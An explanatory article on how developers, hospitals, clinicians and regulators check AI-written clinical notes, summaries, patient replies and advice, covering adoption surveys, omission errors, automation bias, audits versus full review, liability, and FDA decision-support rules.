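# Human oversight of AI-generated clinical content by developers, hospitals and regulators

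## What AI writes in clinics and who checks it

AI-generated clinical content is text that an AI system writes for patient care, such as visit notes, record summaries, messages to patients and treatment recommendations. Most of it now comes from large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on huge collections of it. The developer is the company or team that builds the system or the product around it and supplies it to the deployer, which is the hospital, clinic or health system that uses it. A clinician usually has to read and approve the text before it takes effect. This arrangement, called the clinician in the loop, is one form of human oversight, which includes every way people check, correct, stop or monitor an AI system's output. Developers, regulators and hospitals also do their own checks, some before the clinician's and some after.

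### Four kinds of content

The best-known product is the ambient scribe, which records a consultation, transcribes the speech and drafts a note for the clinician to edit and sign. Other systems condense years of a patient's records into a page before an appointment, or write the discharge summary that the patient's next doctor will rely on. Some draft replies to messages that patients send through a portal, the secure website of their hospital or practice. Clinicians also ask AI systems questions about a patient and get back possible diagnoses or treatments. Software that gives clinicians such information or recommendations is called clinical decision support.

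Some kinds of AI-generated text are harder to check than others because doctors have less to compare them with. A doctor reading an AI scribe's note took part in the conversation, but *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* (Preston, Habli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the doctor may be checking it hours later, from memory. A doctor reading a chart summary may never have read the chart, since the summary is meant to save that work. Advice can be harder still to check. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, clinicians often use AI to explore treatments outside their own specialty, where they know least about what a good answer should contain.

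All four kinds are in wide use. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 1,342 US physicians reported which uses of AI they had adopted in their practice.

| Use of AI in the physician's practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
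| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to portal messages | 9% | 19% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

In all, 72% of physicians surveyed in January and February reported at least one use of AI. The survey's more widely quoted figure of 81% also counts physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. By November, more than half of physicians surveyed by Doximity, an online network for doctors, said they used AI daily (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*).

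The 17% figure for assistive diagnosis probably understates how many physicians take advice from AI, because most of the advice they seek is not about diagnosis. The Harvard study followed OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinicians' questions with AI. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of the queries. Diagnosis accounted for 13.9%, well behind treatment and management.

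Hospitals may have AI scribes that their doctors seldom use, so adoption figures need careful reading. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports that in June 2025, 62.6% of US hospitals using records software from Epic, the country's largest vendor, belonged to a health system that had installed a scribe or was installing one. In Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, only 32% of the more than 1,800 clinicians with access to a scribe used it in more than half of their visits.

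Estimates of how many British general practitioners (GPs) use AI scribes vary widely. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, surveyed 598 GPs and found that 40% used a scribe, on average in 60% of their consultations. Two surveys through the website Doctors.net.uk found lower rates. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports 14% in August 2025. The rate was about 21% in January 2026, based on the counts for notes written during the consultation in *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*, by Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues (2026). Derksen and colleagues' respondents were younger than the GP workforce and more often male, which may explain part of the gap. Use is clearly rising, but 40% looks high for British GPs as a whole. Blease and colleagues also found that 52% of GPs used generative AI of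 some kind. Half of those users wrote letters with it, and more than a quarter used it for differential diagnosis, listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms.

### A draft reply with something missing

In an invented example, a patient who takes simvastatin for her cholesterol develops a chest infection, and an urgent-care clinic outside her usual health system prescribes the antibiotic clarithromycin. She writes to her own practice to ask whether she should take the tablets with food and whether the metallic taste is normal. An AI system drafts a friendly reply saying that she can take the tablets with or without food, that the taste is a common side effect that will pass, and that she should finish the course and write again if the fever persists.

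Every sentence in the draft is sound, but it doesn't mention the interaction between clarithromycin and simvastatin or the need to stop the statin. Clarithromycin slows the body's breakdown of simvastatin, and the two together can destroy muscle tissue and damage the kidneys. Doctors normally stop the statin until the antibiotic course is over.

The error is an omission, which means that the text leaves out clinically important information. The other main type is the fabrication, often called a hallucination, which is a statement that the source material does not support. It would have been a fabrication if the draft had reassured the patient that last week's kidney test was normal when she had no such test. Either type can matter clinically. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) asked hospital staff in Romania about errors, such as a fabricated finding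 or a missing diagnosis, that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety if nobody had corrected them.

Omissions are harder to notice than fabrications. A reader who doubts the sentence about the kidney test can open the laboratory results and find nothing there. To notice an omission, the reader has to work out independently what a good reply would contain and then compare the draft with that list, which is most of the work of writing the reply. Readers are less likely to do this when the prose is fluent, because a well-ordered answer looks finished. Preston and colleagues reason similarly about scribes, arguing that conspicuous fabrications may be easy to catch, while omissions and small shifts of meaning can pass as plausible.

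Omissions also seem to account for much of the potential harm, at least in advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on real requests that generalist doctors had sent to specialists, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The scoring partly explains this, because it penalised a system for every appropriate action it failed to recommend, and a short answer can leave out many. But a patient who does not get a needed warning is still at risk, even if the warning was left out to keep the reply short.

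### Five points where someone could stop it

The developer tests the product before any hospital has it. The developer can see how the system works, what instructions it runs on and which parts of the record it receives. It can also try the system on thousands of cases and fix a fault for every customer at once. But the developer cannot see this patient, and its tests will expose the missing warning only if somebody wrote a case in which the medication list shows the danger while the patient asks about something else. Even one such case may not be enough. Wu and colleagues built 1,000 variants of their 100 cases, and every model did worse when they changed details that should not have affected the answer.

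A regulator reviews the product's stated purpose, the developer's evidence, and reports of harm from many hospitals, but it does not read individual replies. It could ask whether the developer tested for drug interactions at all, a question that a single practice may be unable to press. Regulators do not review every product, because some, such as scribes, typically do not count as medical devices in the UK, as Preston and colleagues note.

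The next check is local validation, in which a hospital tests the product on its own patients and workflows. Staff can discover problems that the developer could not know about, such as the system never receiving the medication list or receiving one that is months out of date. But a small test can miss rare errors. If one reply in 1,000 lacks a vital warning, a hospital that tests 200 replies has about an 18% chance of finding at least one such reply. Some tools reach patients without any local test. Of the current scribe users whom Derksen and colleagues surveyed, 63% gave a colleague's recommendation as a reason for choosing their product, and 26% said that their practice had commissioned it.

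Then a clinician reads the draft. AHRQ, the US federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, calls this clinician the "final filter". Nobody else sees the reply before it goes out, and the clinician can open the patient's record and change the wording. This is a strong argument for clinician review, because no earlier check can take account of a prescription that an outside clinic wrote yesterday. But the doctor has to think of the simvastatin without any prompt from the draft. Careful reading alone may not help, because a doctor could verify every line of this draft and find each one correct. In Stoiacovici and colleagues' survey, regular users said that they verified, on average, 70% of AI outputs line by line, and those who trusted the tools more tended to verify less.

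Automation bias makes it harder to check a draft. It is the tendency to follow automated output despite evidence that it is wrong (an error of commission) or to miss what the output fails to mention (an error of omission). Approving a draft that told the patient to double her simvastatin, with the correct dose visible in the chart, would be an error of commission. The draft in this case leaves out the interaction, so the doctor risks an error of omission by overlooking something that would have come to mind when writing from scratch. AHRQ names time pressure and heavy workload as conditions that encourage the bias. It also describes a related problem, automation complacency, in which people monitor a system poorly because it is so reliable, as a doctor might after approving several hundred good drafts in a row.

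After the reply has been sent, the remaining check is post-deployment monitoring, which continues to measure a product's errors and effects in use. Hospitals already pair the introduction of scribes with monitoring dashboards and compliance reviews, according to PYMNTS's *Ambient AI Redefines Clinical Productivity at Scale*. Monitoring can reveal patterns that no single reader would notice, such as a run of replies about antibiotics that lack warnings. It comes too late for this patient unless someone phones her within a day or two. Its usefulness also depends on what the hospital measures. If the hospital judges quality by how often clinicians edit the drafts, it counts a reply that the doctor sent unchanged as a success. It would learn otherwise only if the patient came back with muscle pain and somebody connected it to the message.

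### Reading everything or auditing a sample

The clinician in the loop reviews every output, while monitoring often relies on an audit, in which reviewers examine a sample. These checks serve different purposes. For illustration, suppose a health system sends 10,000 AI-drafted replies a month, ten of which lack a vital warning. Reading every reply for half a minute would take clinicians about 83 hours. They would see all ten faulty replies and could stop them, but would have only half a minute to notice each omission. In the same time, auditors could spend ten minutes on each of 500 replies, long enough to open the medication list and look for what is missing. However, a random sample of that size would contain none of the ten faulty replies in about six months out of ten.

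An audit therefore gives a fair estimate of how common ordinary errors are but is poor at catching rare ones. Wu and colleagues similarly object that, in safety studies, expert review of a selection of AI answers "cannot systematically detect the rare but severe failures". Reading every output avoids this problem in theory, but in practice it catches only the errors that the half-minute reading can catch.

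### Who does the check, who answers for it and who pays

Suppose the practice gives a nurse the task of reading the drafts. The practice's medical director may be accountable for the check, which means answering for whether it happens and whether the nurse has the time and access to records to do it properly. If the patient's kidneys fail, a court may decide that the doctor, the practice or the developer is liable, meaning legally required to compensate her. One person can carry all three responsibilities, as a doctor working alone often does, but they can also fall to people who never meet.

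Statements about responsibility for AI text tend to combine checking the text with being liable for it. Patient Safety Learning's *Who owns ambient AI documentation errors?* (2026) summarises interviews with chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee clinical software in US health systems. Most agreed that the clinician remains the final checkpoint before a note enters the record. Wu and colleagues write that developers expect physicians to review every output and assume responsibility for it. Derksen and colleagues report that in June 2025 NHS England, which runs the health service in England, told GPs that liability for AI scribes rests with the individual user or the practice.

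There is a case for making one named person responsible for a check, since people easily leave a shared check to someone else. But naming the doctor does not ensure that the doctor sees the simvastatin. Preston and colleagues write that "formal responsibility should not be confused with effective oversight". Whether the patient gets her warning therefore depends on who is assigned the check at each of the five points and how well that check works.

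## Theoretical arguments about when a human check works

Doubts about whether people can reliably check a machine's work are much older than medical AI. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, argued that automation leaves people with the work they do worst. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" with little support. Much of that work is monitoring, and if the system goes wrong, the operator has to take over or call someone more experienced.

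People are poor monitors. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Taking over from an automatic system is also hard, because skills fade without use. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the central contradiction that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job more reliably or cheaply than the operator, and then asks the operator to monitor it. The operator must also stay skilled to know what to look for.

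Aviation has struggled with overreliance on automation for decades. According to *Flight rules for clinical AI*, a senior pilot coined the phrase "children of the magenta line" for younger pilots who followed the autopilot's computer-drawn course and lacked the skill and confidence to fly by hand. A doctor who no longer writes replies to patients from scratch could similarly lose the habit of running through the medication list, which would have caught the missing simvastatin warning.

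The half-hour limit for control-room operators does not carry over directly to doctors. A plant operator watches a continuous process, while a doctor handles one draft at a time, has to sign each one and can compare it with the record. But as the AI improves, its remaining errors become rarer and harder to spot. Doctors would stay alert if an AI scribe garbled every third drug name, but they would get almost no practice at noticing a missing vital warning if the scribe left one out only once in 1,000 drafts.

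### Responsibility without control

Suppose the patient in the earlier example keeps taking both drugs and her kidneys fail. No engineer wrote the faulty reply or could have predicted it. The practice bought a product with good test results, and the doctor who approved the draft did not know that the system receives no prescriptions from outside clinics. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where control was spread so widely among people and machines that it is hard to say who should answer for the harm.

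*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) summarises four responsibility gaps that the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish. When AI-generated clinical content harms a patient, there may be nobody to blame (culpability), nobody who can explain to the patient what went wrong (moral accountability), nobody who can explain it to the public (public accountability), and nobody whose job it was to prevent the harm (active responsibility).

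Meaningful human control, a standard proposed in debates about autonomous weapons, requires that people, not computers, stay in control of important decisions and so remain morally responsible for them. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* (Hille, Hummel and Braun, 2023) draws on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's argument that keeping a human in the loop is not enough, because the human may lack useful information or real options, or may not understand how the system behaves.

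Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to the facts and human reasons that matter in the situation. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand it well enough to take responsibility for what it does. A system that drafts the same reply whether or not simvastatin is on the medication list fails the tracking condition, even if a doctor presses "send" each time. It also fails the tracing condition if nobody at the developer or the practice knows which records it receives.

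The standard is still vague in medicine. Hille and colleagues reviewed 42 health-related publications that used the term, and 28 of them gave it only one or two paragraphs. The publications most often named designers as the people who make control possible and clinicians as those who exercise it. The review covers literature only up to September 2021, before large language models reached clinics, but it is still common for one group to decide what a reviewer can see and change while another does the reviewing.

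The concept of a "moral crumple zone" describes what happens when responsibility falls on someone who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, the nearest human operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technological system. For example, a trainee might sign an AI-written discharge summary that omits a blood thinner, the last of 30 summaries on that shift, and the patient might then have a stroke. If the inquiry blames the trainee's proofreading and recommends retraining, the product and the staffing stay the same.

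In *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue that clinicians may bear legal liability for an AI system's recommendations while having little say in how it reaches them. In their example, a system recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The clinician can accept or overrule the advice, but may not know that the system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. If the patient comes to harm, the clinician is the easiest person to sue, because proving a defect in opaque software is slow and expensive. The employer may pay the compensation, but only after a finding that the clinician was at fault. Tom Lawton, who leads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, lists his own potential liability among his competing interests.

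*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* gives two reasons why it matters who is liable even when the patient receives compensation: a lawsuit harms a clinician even if the employer pays, and software companies have no incentive to make their systems safer than profit requires if nobody can hold them liable for errors. The second reason makes the liability sink a safety problem as well as an unfair arrangement. That reason is somewhat overstated, because a developer can also lose customers over a dangerous product, but only if the customers notice the danger and trace it to the product.

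### What a reviewer needs

These concepts concern who should answer for a harm more than whether a particular check will prevent one. Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen address the question of prevention more directly in a commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, they name four conditions for effective human judgement: reviewers must understand the system, have enough time to examine its output, have the authority to disagree with it, and be able to intervene when something is wrong.

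The doctor reviewing the clarithromycin reply could fail on any of these conditions. She may not know that the system never sees outside prescriptions, or she may have only half a minute for each message. She may lack authority if the practice expects her to send the drafts as they stand. Even if she has the authority to stop a bad draft, she cannot use it when the software sends the reply automatically after an hour. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to secure these conditions from procurement through to the product's retirement, so that safety does not depend on individual vigilance.

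Van de Sande and colleagues ask whether an oversight arrangement as a whole meets the four conditions. Atiku and colleagues build on those conditions but apply them to one named reviewer with one specific duty to check, comparing what the duty demands with what that reviewer can actually do. They use the term "oversight asymmetry" for a case in which the reviewer lacks the information, time or authority that the check requires, and the shortfall hinders finding, correcting or reporting a problem. One serious shortfall is enough to create an asymmetry, but a heavy responsibility does not create one if the reviewer has the means to meet it.

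The same doctor may be well equipped for one check and badly equipped for another. Two minutes may be enough to review the AI-written note of a consultation that has just ended, but far too little to check a one-page summary of a 400-page record the doctor has never opened. An assessment of the hospital's oversight in general could easily miss this difference, especially if the hospital gives all its reviewers the same training and editing rights.

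Atiku and colleagues also distinguish authority over a single output from authority over the system. A clinician may be allowed to correct every draft but have no way to get a recurring fault fixed. Each correction then protects one patient, but the fault keeps appearing in later drafts.

The researchers developed the concept through a study of 64 public Reddit threads with 2,848 comments and replies. They had planned to study AI-written discharge documents for newborns but found almost no threads about them. They therefore compared threads about hospital discharge, most of which did not involve AI, with a much smaller set about AI-written documents. In one discharge thread, every nurse on a newborn unit had refused to sign off a discharge they considered unsafe, and the nurse manager completed the paperwork instead. The nurses had the relevant knowledge but lacked the authority to stop the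 discharge. In another case, a nurse practitioner was sometimes the only clinician to see a patient that day, but a senior doctor always reviewed the patient before discharge. The researchers did not count this as an asymmetry, because the nurse practitioner could always pass on a concern to someone with the power to act.

The threads about AI show how much the work of checking can vary. A rehabilitation clinician received a well-written AI discharge summary that listed a patient's new drugs but did not explain an unusual combination of painkillers or say whether the patient had had a seizure. To check such a summary, a clinician has to find the missing reasoning in the record, if anyone wrote it down. Other users were happier. One always read the AI summary and added what was missing, and still estimated that the tool had at least halved the time spent. Several valued links from each statement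 to its source note, which make it quicker to verify what the summary includes but do not reveal what it leaves out.

This evidence makes the concept plausible but does not show how common the problem is. Only seven threads concerned AI-written documents or communication, four of them supplied the main evidence on checking, and the researchers could not verify who the contributors were. The concept also sets no threshold for how large a shortfall must be, so two hospitals could disagree about the same reviewer. Bainbridge's argument suggests that a reviewer with enough knowledge, time and authority may still become complacent, so meeting all the conditions makes a good check possible but does not guarantee one.

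### Adding a second check

Adding a second reviewer to back up an unreliable one helps to the extent that the second catches errors the first missed. In an illustration with invented numbers, an AI system writes 1,000 drafts, and 50 contain a harmful error.

| Checks on the 50 faulty drafts | Faulty drafts left |
|---|---|
| One check that catches 60% | 20 |
| A second, independent check that also catches 60% | 8 |
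| A second check that catches 60% but misses the same errors as the first | 20 |
| Two independent checks that catch only 40% each | 18 |

If two reviewers check 50 faulty drafts and each catches 60% when working alone, the first check catches 30 and leaves 20. If the second check is independent, meaning that its chance of catching an error does not depend on whether the first check caught it, it catches 60% of those 20 and leaves 8. If both reviewers find the same errors easy and the same errors hard, the second would catch the same 30, and all 20 remain. Most real pairs of checks probably fall somewhere in between. In general, the number left is the number of faulty drafts multiplied by the share that the first check misses and the share of those misses that the second check also misses.

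A hospital that measures each reviewer separately could not tell whether 8 faulty drafts remain or 20, because each reviewer scores 60% in both cases. It would have to test both reviewers on the same drafts and count the errors that both missed.

Reviewers are likely to miss the same errors when they lack the same information. Two doctors who read the same fluent reply without opening the medication list will probably both miss a simvastatin interaction. A second AI system that receives the same incomplete record lacks the same information, however good its reasoning. Studies that have people and models judge the same text can measure how much their errors overlap.

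A weaker check can therefore be more useful than a stronger one. Suppose the second check is a simple program that compares drug names with a list of dangerous combinations. It catches only 15 of the 50 faulty drafts, or 30%, but 12 of them are among the 20 that the doctor missed. That leaves 8 faulty drafts undetected, the same number that would remain if the second check were an independent reader who catches 60%.

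Extra checks can also weaken the ones already in place. The last row of the table shows what could happen if each reader relaxed because the other was also checking. Two readers who each catch 40% leave 18 faulty drafts, hardly better than one careful reader. A hospital that adds a check should therefore track both how many errors the new check finds and whether the first reader's detection rate changes.

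### The case against relying on clinicians

Three publications from 2026 argue that hospitals and regulators depend too heavily on clinicians to check AI-generated content. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) argues that this dependence shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, considers clinicians poorly prepared for the job. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh and colleagues, Lancet, 2026) describes the human in the loop as "symbolic reassurance". The three arguments rest on similar premises, which are more plausible for some kinds of AI-generated clinical content than for others.

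One premise is that clinicians do not know enough about the systems. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes Price's example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays at the hospital where it was developed but failed elsewhere. It had learned to recognise features of the hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. A doctor looking at one X-ray cannot see this. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that a single reviewer will miss harms that fall on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups.

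The usual reply, that clinicians know the patient, answers only part of the objection. A doctor who remembers a patient's rash from last month can correct a draft that recommends penicillin, but cannot tell from one reply that the system leaves out more warnings when patients write in poor English. Many errors in notes and messages concern facts about one patient, so the objection's premise is weaker for clinical text than for X-rays. It is somewhat stronger when the reader does not know the patient, as when a doctor covers a colleague's inbox or relies on a chart summary.

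Another premise is that clinicians lack time. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe them as already at the limits of their time and attention. Price considers the problem worst in poorly funded settings, where hospitals also lack the staff to test AI products themselves. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that in low- and middle-income countries, oversight that assumes constant human availability is "structurally unrealistic and possibly risk-enhancing".

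Defenders of clinician review reply that professional duty already covers delegated work. Senior doctors sign off trainees' notes and answer for tasks they delegate, and a physician's commentary, KevinMD's *AI governance in health care* (2026), states that "responsibility never transfers to software". But a duty to check does not give doctors more time to do it. Supervision of a trainee also works partly because the senior doctor can ask questions, learns where the trainee is weak and reads less closely as trust grows. Trust in an AI system can suddenly become outdated. One physician in the Reddit study had to recheck AI workflows periodically because their output deteriorated as the underlying model changed.

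The duty reply is more persuasive as a claim about who should decide. A doctor with a professional duty to the patient has good reason to refuse to sign a draft they had no time to read, and to ask the hospital for that time. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, likewise describes what patient care requires when he says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop", but his statement does not settle how many errors those physicians will catch.

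The critics also argue that clinicians tend to accept the AI's output, partly because of automation bias and partly because disagreeing brings extra work and legal risk. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who sees a harmless thyroid cyst on an ultrasound scan that an AI tool flags as probable cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and risking a lawsuit if the tool turns out to be right. The argument is convincing for diagnostic advice but applies less to draft messages, where adding "stop your simvastatin" takes a few seconds and nobody asks the doctor to justify it. The greater danger with drafts is that the doctor will miss an error, rather than be afraid to correct it.

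Together these premises make a strong case that clinician review is unreliable, but they do not show that hospitals should abandon it. In the illustration above, a reader who misses 40% of the harmful errors still stops 30 of them, and anyone who removes that reader needs another way to stop them. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, largely agree with this assessment but propose design changes to make human vigilance more effective.

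The three publications suggest different remedies. Abulibdeh and colleagues want more people involved, including community bodies with the power to suspend harmful systems, and want institutions to carry more of the liability. Price wants hospitals and regulators to give clinicians clear, limited checking roles for now, with training and support. In the longer term, Price wants developers to test AI systems for use with little or no clinician oversight, while experts audit random samples of the systems' output.

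Price's long-term proposal depends on some tools proving safe enough to use without review of each output. There are already examples outside clinical text. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* describes a tool that reports normal chest X-rays on its own and removes them from the radiologist's worklist, while people regularly audit a sample. Hardian, a consultancy, has an interest in the approach because the tool's developer is its client, but the example shows that a certified product can work this way.

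Some doctors and investors go further and argue that human review may do harm. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a JAMA essay co-written by the former White House adviser Zeke Emanuel, argues that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, doctors who try to correct it are likely to make the results worse. Khosla Ventures, which invests in AI companies, features the essay on its website. In the earlier illustration, if the reader who caught 30 harmful errors also introduced a harmful error into 4% of the 950 sound drafts, the review would add 38 errors and do more harm than good.

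How often a human reviewer makes a correct AI output worse depends on the task. A doctor can easily overrule a correct diagnosis but is less likely to introduce errors into an accurate note of a conversation from that morning. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI alone can outperform people with access to the same AI at complex medical reasoning. But it notes that the studies showing this do not cover the breadth of clinical practice, and that many participants had never used advanced generative AI.

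Testers can show that a tool is safe without review, but this takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If they find no harmful errors in about 150 randomly chosen drafts, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 20 in 1,000, the rate that remained after one check in the illustration. To show a rate below one in 1,000 with the same confidence, they need about 3,000 drafts without a harmful error. They must read each draft much more carefully than a busy clinician could, because a draft with a missed error is counted as error-free. They may have to start again after a major update to the model.

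A hospital that limits unreviewed use to simple cases needs a safe way to recognise them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues that deciding whether a case is simple is itself a high-stakes clinical decision, because what looks like ordinary pneumonia may be the start of a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. The same problem arises with patient messages. The patient on simvastatin asked only about food and a metallic taste, and a system that sorted messages by the question asked would probably have classed hers as routine.

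## What regulators require of developers, hospitals and clinicians

Most regulators examine an AI product only if it counts as a medical device, which depends largely on what the developer intends it to do. AI-generated clinical content often falls between software that books appointments, which is not a device, and software that detects strokes on brain scans, which is. In the United States, part of the legal test is whether a clinician can check the software's advice, so clinician review also affects which products the government examines.

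### The US exemption for decision support

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support from device regulation. A software function is exempt if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
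2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that the developer does not intend the professional to "rely primarily" on them.

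A program that warns doctors about drug interactions can meet all four criteria. It reads a medication list, which is text, and compares it with published interaction data. For example, it might recommend that a doctor stop a patient's simvastatin while the patient takes clarithromycin, and show both prescriptions and the evidence. The program would fail the first criterion if it also analysed the patient's heart tracing, and the third if it sent its advice directly to the patient.

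The fourth criterion is the hardest for a large language model to meet. In its guidance, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, how it works and how well it performed in testing. It also recommends that the software show which patient information it used and flag missing or unusual data. A developer can't easily explain how a language model got from a patient's record to a recommendation, and the reasons the model writes may not match how it reached its answer. But the software can cite a guideline, and a doctor can judge whether the guideline supports the advice.

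That is a reasonable safeguard against fabrications, but it does little about omissions such as the missing simvastatin warning. An alert about missing data would help only if the system could detect the omission.

The FDA does not consider the fourth criterion met when software supports an urgent decision, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. This rule depends on the type of decision, not the clinician's workload, so a tool for routine prescribing can qualify even if the doctors who use it have half a minute for each case.

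If a product meets all four criteria, its developer does not have to send the FDA any evidence that it works. The clinician's review takes the place of the FDA's, but the law requires only that the clinician be able to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine, so it cannot order a doctor to carry out that review, and it has no routine way of learning how often doctors do. The exemption depends on how the developer designs and markets the product, so it is not lost just because busy doctors rely on the product heavily.

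Scribes usually avoid device regulation in another way. The same Act excludes administrative software, as well as electronic records functions that do not interpret a patient's data for diagnosis or treatment. A scribe that writes down what the doctor and patient said fits these exclusions fairly well. A chart summary is harder to classify, because choosing which findings a doctor will see is a kind of interpretation. Draft replies to patients are also hard to classify, because the text addresses the patient but goes to a clinician first. Developers initially decide for themselves whether their products are exempt.

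The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that use generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive after the FDA's discussion paper came out in August 2026. Generative AI produces new text or images and includes large language models. The tools that now draft notes, summaries and replies in US clinics therefore lack FDA authorisation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted in the article, described most generative tools on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Some developers are trying to enter the regulated market. The FDA has given breakthrough designation, which offers developers closer contact with its reviewers, to a tool that drafts radiology reports from chest X-rays.

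### The January 2026 guidance

In 2022 the FDA interpreted the third criterion narrowly. Software that offered a doctor a list of options could be exempt, but software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment could not. The FDA made this distinction because it considered automation bias more likely when people see a single answer.

The FDA relaxed this position in January 2026. It now does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This is enforcement discretion, so the software may still legally be a device, and the FDA can end the policy without congressional approval.

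A good argument for the change is that adding inferior drugs to the screen just to make a list does not help the doctor or the patient. Levothyroxine, for example, is the standard treatment for an underactive thyroid. But the developer initially decides that only one option is appropriate. If the developer is wrong, a doctor who sees one recommendation has to think of the alternatives unaided, which is also why omissions are hard to notice. The change therefore lets more products rely on the clinician's review alone, in cases where the screen gives the clinician less to compare.

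### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. On the page introducing the paper, the FDA stresses that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The agency also leaves open whether it already has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

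The paper sorts software functions by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. It divides independence into four levels, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples of them.

| Position on the activity axis | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Gives information, such as a patient's risk of a future heart attack or stroke |
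| Informational, action-directing | Urges a particular step, such as seeking emergency care |
| Action-taking, supervised | Acts under a clinician's supervision, for example by starting a set of orders |
| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Takes such actions without supervision |

The seriousness of a clinical decision can matter more than how independently the software acts. Letting software prescribe an antibiotic on its own for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than using it to start clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, where a mistake can cause a fatal bleed. The FDA is also considering a higher risk rating for functions such as laboratory measurements, even when the software recommends nothing, because users often can't verify the basis for the result.

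The reply about clarithromycin shows why it can be difficult to place a product on the first axis. It looks informational because it answers two factual questions, but it also directs an action by telling the patient to finish the course. A longer exchange could shift from informing to directing, so the FDA is considering whether to test conversational products across whole conversations. The agency also asks whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes advice less directive. Tools that patients use directly may need tighter controls because patients are less able to recognise errors, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

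The FDA drew on the way doctors qualify for its approach to testing before release. A product would first undergo benchmark tests of its clinical knowledge and safety behaviour, similar to a doctor's written exams. The developer would then confirm that it works in practice, a stage similar to a doctor's supervised practice. Methods for this second stage include running the product on past patient records, randomised trials and shadow deployment, in which the product produces output in a working clinic but nobody uses it for care. Developers would test the finished product as clinicians will use it, because instructions, data connections and screen design can change how a model behaves.

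The analogy with doctors has limits. An examiner can infer from a sample of questions that a doctor knows related material, because a person who can answer one question on a topic can usually answer similar ones. A language model may answer a hard question correctly and then fail when someone rewords it, as Wu and colleagues found with the models they tested. Developers normally derive the pass mark for a test from a specification of what the product should do. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the FDA does not discuss how to write one for a product whose output varies. Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, argues that this question should come before the questions about risk and testing.

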